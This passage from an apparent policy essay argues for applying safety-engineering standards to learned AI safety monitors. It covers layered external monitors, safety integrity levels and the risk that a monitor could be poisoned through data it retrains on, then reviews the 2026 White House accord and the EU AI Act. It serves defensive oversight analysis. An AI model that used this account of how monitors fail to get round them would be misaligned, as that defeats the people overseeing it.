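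Feakins and colleagues also argue that AI researchers' safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, concentrate too much on tests just before release. Aircraft safety depends on careful engineering decisions throughout development as well as on testing. A safety case should similarly cover a system from its design until it goes out of service. For a monitor retrained weekly, the case would have to cover each retraining, because a case written for the first version would be out of date within a week.

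*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) applies the layered design directly. It proposes a verifiable monitor, outside the AI component, that detects failures and brings the system to a safe state. It argues that this could satisfy ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, even if the AI component fails without any sign.

The main objection is that safety integrity levels (SILs) would suggest a precision that nobody can justify. For ordinary software, a SIL mostly reflects the rigour of the development process. Khlaaf (2023) supports using safety engineering for AI, but argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that such rigour is not enough for machine learning. The design of a model determines how it learns but not what it will learn, so a developer could follow every recommended technique and still have a monitor that accepts a harmful request.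 An adversary makes this worse, because a published reliability figure describes past attacks and the next attacker will look for a different attack.

Feakins and colleagues concede part of this. They mention long-standing reservations about SILs and expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has criticised safety cases for their effect on how people reason and would rather developers concentrated on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that collecting evidence about risks throughout development is what a safety case is for. Good safety cases do serve that purpose, but a company may not write a good one.

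The objection weakens the standard's numerical targets much more than its structural rules. A developer can keep an agent out of its monitor's training data, or cap daily payments, without estimating how often anyone will attack. Claiming that a learned monitor is "SIL 2" requires both a demand rate and a failure probability, and a developer facing an adaptive opponent has neither. It seems best to adopt the rules on separation, change control and manual stops, and to assign integrity levels only to outer layers simple enough to test.

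### Commitments on internal controls

The large AI developers' main joint commitment in the United States does not currently require any of this. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as a self-regulatory framework built on independent audits and "robust internal controls".

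The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some in December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The commitments remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

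These commitments apply independence to people, namely the auditor and the board committee. None of the five requires a monitor to be independent of the data it learns from, or requires a fixed layer outside the monitor. The EU AI Act comes closer because it requires high-risk systems to be protected against data poisoning, but it does not require a separate layer either.

The auditors could still raise the question, depending on what the companies ask them to examine. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells AI assurance services and would benefit from stricter rules, but her question is reasonable. A company could currently meet all five commitments with a monitor that retrains itself every night on its users' conversations. The internal standards due in January are the most natural place for rules on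 who can write to a monitor's training data and who approves each new version.
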